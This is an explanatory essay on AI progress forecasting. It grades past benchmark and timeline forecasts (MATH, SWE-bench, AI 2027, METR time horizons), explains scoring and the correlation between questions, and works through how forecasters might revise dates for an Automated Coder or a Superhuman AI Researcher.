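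The Anthropic result could offset much of the delay that Naam's comparison implies. By the rule of thumb that five index points double the 80% horizon, an index that rises twice as fast halves the doubling time. With a doubling time of 2 months instead of 4, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 167 hours in 19 months instead of 37. Nineteen months is close to the 17 a forecaster would get by taking the benchmark horizon at face value and assuming no acceleration. But she should not simply apply both corrections, because the 4-month trend already includes models from the faster period, the whole industry may not match one company's pace, and growth on well-specified tasks may not carry over to the tasks in OpenAI's data.

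## Judging past forecasts and updating the long-run one

Public forecasts of benchmark scores go back to 2021, and enough of their target dates have passed to compare them with the actual scores. Forecasters have guessed too low more often than too high. But their biggest error on a benchmark was in 2022, and in 2025 they were mostly close. A forecaster can learn from these results, but usually less than the size of a miss suggests.

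### The record since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published predictions he had commissioned from professional forecasters. The forecasters predicted the best scores in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The best MATH score was about four times their median forecast, and almost as high as they had expected for 2025.

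*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a larger survey of 421 respondents, which AI Digest ran between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The results for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The table also includes forecasts for the end of 2026 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and from Cotra, who published hers in January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

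| Question | Forecast made | Due | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | August 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | August 2021 | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | Winter 2024–25 | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Winter 2024–25 | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Winter 2024–25 | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
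| OSWorld (computer use) | Winter 2024–25 | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Winter 2024–25 | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Winter 2024–25 | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | Winter 2024–25 | End of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Longest 80% horizon (panel) | Spring 2026 | End of 2026 | About 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
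| Longest 50% horizon (Cotra) | January 2026 | End of 2026 | 24 hours | About a working week, reported in November |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Cotra) | January 2026 | End of 2026 | 169 | 167 by September |

The last three questions were still open in late November 2026, but the panel's forecast already looked much too low. With a doubling time of 4 months, the 80% horizon would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to 3.4 hours in about two weeks, and reach about 12 hours by the end of the year. Some panellists may have answered before METR published the May figure.

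Cotra's initial 20th and 80th percentiles for the 50% horizon were 15 and about 40 hours. In February, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she would now guess over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. Faisal relays a figure of about a working week for the leading models by November. If that means 40 hours, her first median was too low and her revision may prove too high. The comparison is loose because her revised guess was about tasks like those in METR's old suite, while the November figure comes from TH2.

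Her two January forecasts also fit together badly. The best index score was then 154, so she expected a gain of 15 points. By the rule of thumb that Naam uses, that horizons double with every five points, this gain would have raised the record from 4.8 hours to about 39. Checking forecasts against each other is easy, and if she had done it here, she would have seen that 24 hours was low.

Respondents to the 2025 survey did no better than chance on risk. They gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy in which lower is better, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25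 from answering 50% every time.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 by the group now called the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating its own development during 2027. The group has since compared the growth of several measures with the scenario. In its August 2026 update, it estimated that real progress was slower than forecast, at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

Small differences in pace shift distant dates by many months. Events that take 24 months in the scenario take 32 months at 75% of its pace and 40 months at 60%. The group calculated that its Automated Coder milestone would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

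The grades depend on choices the scenario's own writers made. They dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which made progress since then look further behind. Their largest numerical error was about public concern, which they had expected to rise much faster. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had. Their forecast that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the American leader was close to their later estimate of about seven months.

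Naam accepts that forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate", but argues that they have been forecasting the wrong thing. *AI 2027* would get a much lower grade if it were judged on his figures for real tasks at OpenAI.

### Were the low forecasts beaten by inflation?

Inflation can explain why a score beat a forecast only if there was more of it than the forecaster expected. A forecast that extends a published trend already includes the inflation in that trend. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours, for example, was based on METR's published horizons. If the outcome is 40 hours, inflation would have to lengthen horizons by a further two-thirds within a year to explain the whole miss. Even the entire gap that Ho and colleagues measured was equivalent to a factor of only about 1.6. Their test could have missed a rapid rise in inflation, but nobody has found one that large in the leading models.

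The pattern of misses in 2025 also counts against score inflation as the main cause. If inflation were the main cause, scores should have beaten the forecasts most on the benchmarks where developers work hardest to raise them. SWE-bench Verified was probably the most heavily targeted of the five, and Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to improve scores on it. But it was the only benchmark where the median forecast was too high. Some respondents had predicted that developers would tune their models to it, so they may have overcorrected.

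That miss may also have been due more to the test than to the models. OpenAI's later audit implied that a model could legitimately score at most about 84%, which is below the median forecast of 88%, so someone who took the result as evidence of slow progress would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Epoch had doubted that faulty tasks held the score down, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10%.

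Cybench is the clearest case of an underestimate in 2025. Some respondents had assumed it was hard, and others thought developers would avoid advertising a model's hacking skills. There is some evidence from outside the benchmark that the gain was real. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 that involved autonomous AI agents, though these don't show how many of the 20 extra points were real.

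Revenue is harder to inflate by training on a test, and it beat the forecast by more than any benchmark did that year. Part of that miss came from an error in the survey question, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point, so the old figure explains about 40% of the $14.4 billion miss. The rest reflects growth that the respondents didn't expect.

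The forecasts for MATH were far too low, and memorised answers can't have been the main reason, because models have since solved far harder problems, including nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4. Overall, the evidence suggests that the low forecasts mostly underestimated real progress on checkable tasks. It supports a much weaker conclusion about research that needs judgement, because none of these questions tested it.

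### Many questions, few independent tests

Five good forecasts are less impressive if one good guess about the pace of AI could have produced them all. For example, OpenAI announced o3 during the 2025 survey, and that one model raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered after the announcement had a large advantage on both questions.

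A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that n related ones are worth:

n(effective) = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between a forecaster's errors on different questions. If ρ is 0.6, five questions count as about 1.5 independent ones. Fifty count as only 1.6, and adding more benchmarks can never raise the total above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. Questions from other years add more information, as do questions about revenue, productivity or public opinion, whose errors are less closely tied to the pace of model improvement.

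The same problem limits what accurate benchmark forecasts can show about long-run views. Half of the respondents to the 2025 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. When it announced the 2026 survey, the AI Futures Project said that the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI was on track for that date. But respondents who expected this to happen after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it sooner.

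People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades. A major difference between them is how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards it. If both expect scores on a benchmark to rise quickly, its results won't settle this disagreement.

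### Why contests favour bold answers

A leaderboard of forecasters has some of the same faults as a leaderboard of models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that when many questions depend on one hidden factor, such as who wins an election, a forecaster who wants to come first should bet heavily on one outcome. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted that he had tried to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible.

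For AI, the hidden factor could be whether progress will be fast or slow. Suppose each has a 50% chance, and a contest has many questions about whether models will pass certain scores. In a fast year, 80% of the answers are yes, and in a slow year 20% are. An honest forecaster gives 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 in either case. A bold one assumes a fast year and gives 80% every time:

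- If the year is fast, her score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, which beats the honest forecaster.
- If it is slow, her score is 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.52, which is far worse.

Her average is 0.34, so the honest forecaster does better in the long run. But if some entrants bet on a fast year and others on a slow one, a bold entrant will win each time. After a fast year, people may trust the winner's next forecast too much.

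There is no sign that anyone played the AI Digest survey this way, but one year's ranking is still weak evidence of skill. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and did well at forecasting Cybench, where scores rose faster than most people expected. Cotra came third even though she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts for each, so that one lucky bet can't decide the ranking. AI Digest's 2026 survey will provide a second period when it resolves.

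### From a settled question to a new date

When a question settles, a forecaster can revise her long-run forecast in four steps:

1. **Check the measurement.** She finds out whether the tasks, harness and scoring rules are still the ones she had in mind, and whether faulty tasks limit the score. If the suite has changed, she uses models measured on both versions to convert the result.
2. **Discount for inflation.** She compares the inflation that tests on fresh tasks suggest with the amount she allowed for in her forecast, and removes only the difference.
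3. **Check transfer.** She estimates how much of the remaining gain shows up in work like that in the long-run question.
4. **Revise.** She allows for noise, then decides whether the surprise changes only the current level of ability or also the future pace.

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster made the same prediction as Cotra, with a median of 24 hours. METR's record at the time was 4.8 hours, so she expected 2.3 doublings during the year. When the question settles, the answer is 40 hours. The surprise is log2(40 / 24), or 0.74 doublings. The findings in this table are invented:

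| Step | What she finds | Surprise left, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 40 hours instead of 24 | 0.74 |
| Measurement | The new suite makes the same models' horizons 10% longer | 0.60 |
| Inflation | Horizons are 20% too long, and she had allowed for 10% | 0.47 |
| Transfer | Horizons on real research tasks grow by half as many doublings | 0.24 |
| Noise | About 60% of a surprise is likely to be real | 0.14 |

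The last row uses the formula for how much of a lead is real. Her range from 15 to 40 hours, between the 20th and 80th percentiles, gives a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. An interval from half of METR's estimate to double it gives 0.51, so the real share is 1 − 0.51² / 0.84², or about 63%. If the interval were as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, the noise would be larger than the total uncertainty she had allowed for, and she would learn almost nothing from the exact figure.

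Before the result, she thought AI would do most research work after another 5 doublings of the horizon on real tasks, counted from the end of 2026. She expected 1.16 of these doublings a year, half the benchmark's rate, which put the date in April 2031. The result showed an extra 0.14 doublings, which leaves 4.86. If the pace stays at 1.16 a year, the date becomes March 2031, six weeks earlier. If the extra 0.14 doublings recur every year, the pace rises to 1.3 and the date becomes September 2030, seven months earlier. One fast year is weak evidence of a lasting change, so she might settle on December 2030.

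If she had used the 40 hours without correction, she would have added the full 0.74 doublings to both the level and the yearly pace, and moved the milestone 25 months earlier. Most of that difference comes from the assumption about pace. Each correction in the table is uncertain, so she could repeat the calculation with higher and lower values to see which correction changes the date most.

### How the AI Futures model uses horizons

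The AI Futures Project uses a far more detailed version of this reasoning. Its model simulates how effective compute grows, including AI's contribution to AI research, and estimates when it will reach the level needed for an Automated Coder. The original model set this level using METR's time horizons.

This makes the forecasting model depend on how METR measures AI as well as on AI itself. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder earlier. The first reason the AI Futures Project listed was its switch to METR's TH1.1 suite, which had made the recent trend steeper without any change in the AI models.

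In August 2026 the group added two other ways to set the required level. One relies on the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other relies on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The group gives uplift the most weight, because it is easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would have. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

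months left = D × log2((U(coder) − 1) / (U(now) − 1))

U(now) is today's uplift, U(coder) is the uplift at the milestone and D is the time in which uplift minus 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's median values were 2 for U(now), 20 for U(coder) and 5 months for D. This gives 5 × log2 19, or about 21 months. The table shows how the date moves when one value changes:

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
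|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median values | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4 today, as in a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2 today, near the top of the range from METR's trial | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 | September 2028 |

Uplift is also hard to measure. The group's estimate of its growth relies partly on two surveys at Anthropic, which gave figures of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 the following April. The first was the median answer of people chosen from the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from the difference in method. The group thinks staff probably overestimate their own uplift, but points out that a constant bias would affect the growth rate less.

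The horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is encouraging, but the methods are not independent, because the same people chose the values for all of them and fed those values into the same model of research and computing. The group acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

### How sensitive the dates are to the trend

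The horizon method has an especially fragile assumption, which is whether each doubling takes as much progress as the last. If later doublings are easier, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. Suppose each doubling takes f times as long as the one before and the first takes D months. Then n doublings take:

D × (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f) months

The AI Futures model applies this idea to effective compute, but calendar months make the effect easier to see. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours and a first doubling of 4 months, the waiting times are:

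| Each doubling takes | Months to 1,280 hours (8 working months) | Months to 41,000 hours (20 working years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 24 | 64 |
| The same time | 20 | 40 |
| 10% less | 16 | 26 |
| 20% less | 13 | 18 |

With a 20% reduction each time, the horizon becomes infinite after 20 months. The assumption matters much more for the longer horizon, and nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

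Cotra gives a reason to expect later doublings to be easier. A one-hour job such as finding a bug is almost impossible to divide, but a month-long project usually splits into parts. If a year of work is mostly a collection of jobs lasting a few weeks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any length. She doubts that this will work completely, because someone still has to understand the whole project, and dividing a six-month project into fully independent pieces might take two months.

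A researcher at METR thinks the model relies too heavily on this assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and that changing this one could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The researcher's alternative has eight parameters and predicts that AI research and development will reach 99% automation in about 2032. A simpler model is easier to check but can leave out something important.

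The forecasters also adjust their model's output. Brendan Halstead got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for mistakes and for obstacles that the model omits.

### The November 2026 update

METR's study of Anthropic changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) much more than any benchmark result had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate from METR's central estimates that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, using a wider set of measures, they had found that progress was behind the scenario.

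The update concerns the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder. It is a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

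The first step of the procedure already raises doubts about so large a revision. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the update, reports that Anthropic's index went from gaining about 15 points a year to about 29. But when METR tried other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the acceleration were 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's overall range, and AI still caused 80% of it, AI would have raised the pace by a factor of only 1.24 instead of 1.7. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to thezvi, so there would have been little reason to revise anything.

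Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration a probability of about 4%. A result that unlikely should change a forecast a great deal if it is correct, but it is also a reason to suspect an error. Suppose METR's method had an 80% chance of detecting the acceleration if it was real and a 10% chance of reporting one if it was not. The probability that it was real would then rise from 4% to 25%, a big change that still leaves the acceleration less likely than not. To raise the probability further, a forecaster would need to trust the method more, have other evidence or conclude that the original 4% was too low.

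thezvi takes the last view. He argues that the companies had been describing this acceleration for months, so people who revised their forecasts sharply in November should have done so earlier. He nevertheless puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat the fastest outcome as the default.

A related question, whether Anthropic has met its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", could be settled sooner. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. The answer depends partly on the comparison period, since a faster baseline than METR's would make the threshold harder to reach.

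The group's forecasts for 2027 also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do slow it and the year ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasts will be neither right nor wrong. To score them, someone needs to decide beforehand how long a pause, or how large a cut in computing, would count as a slowdown.
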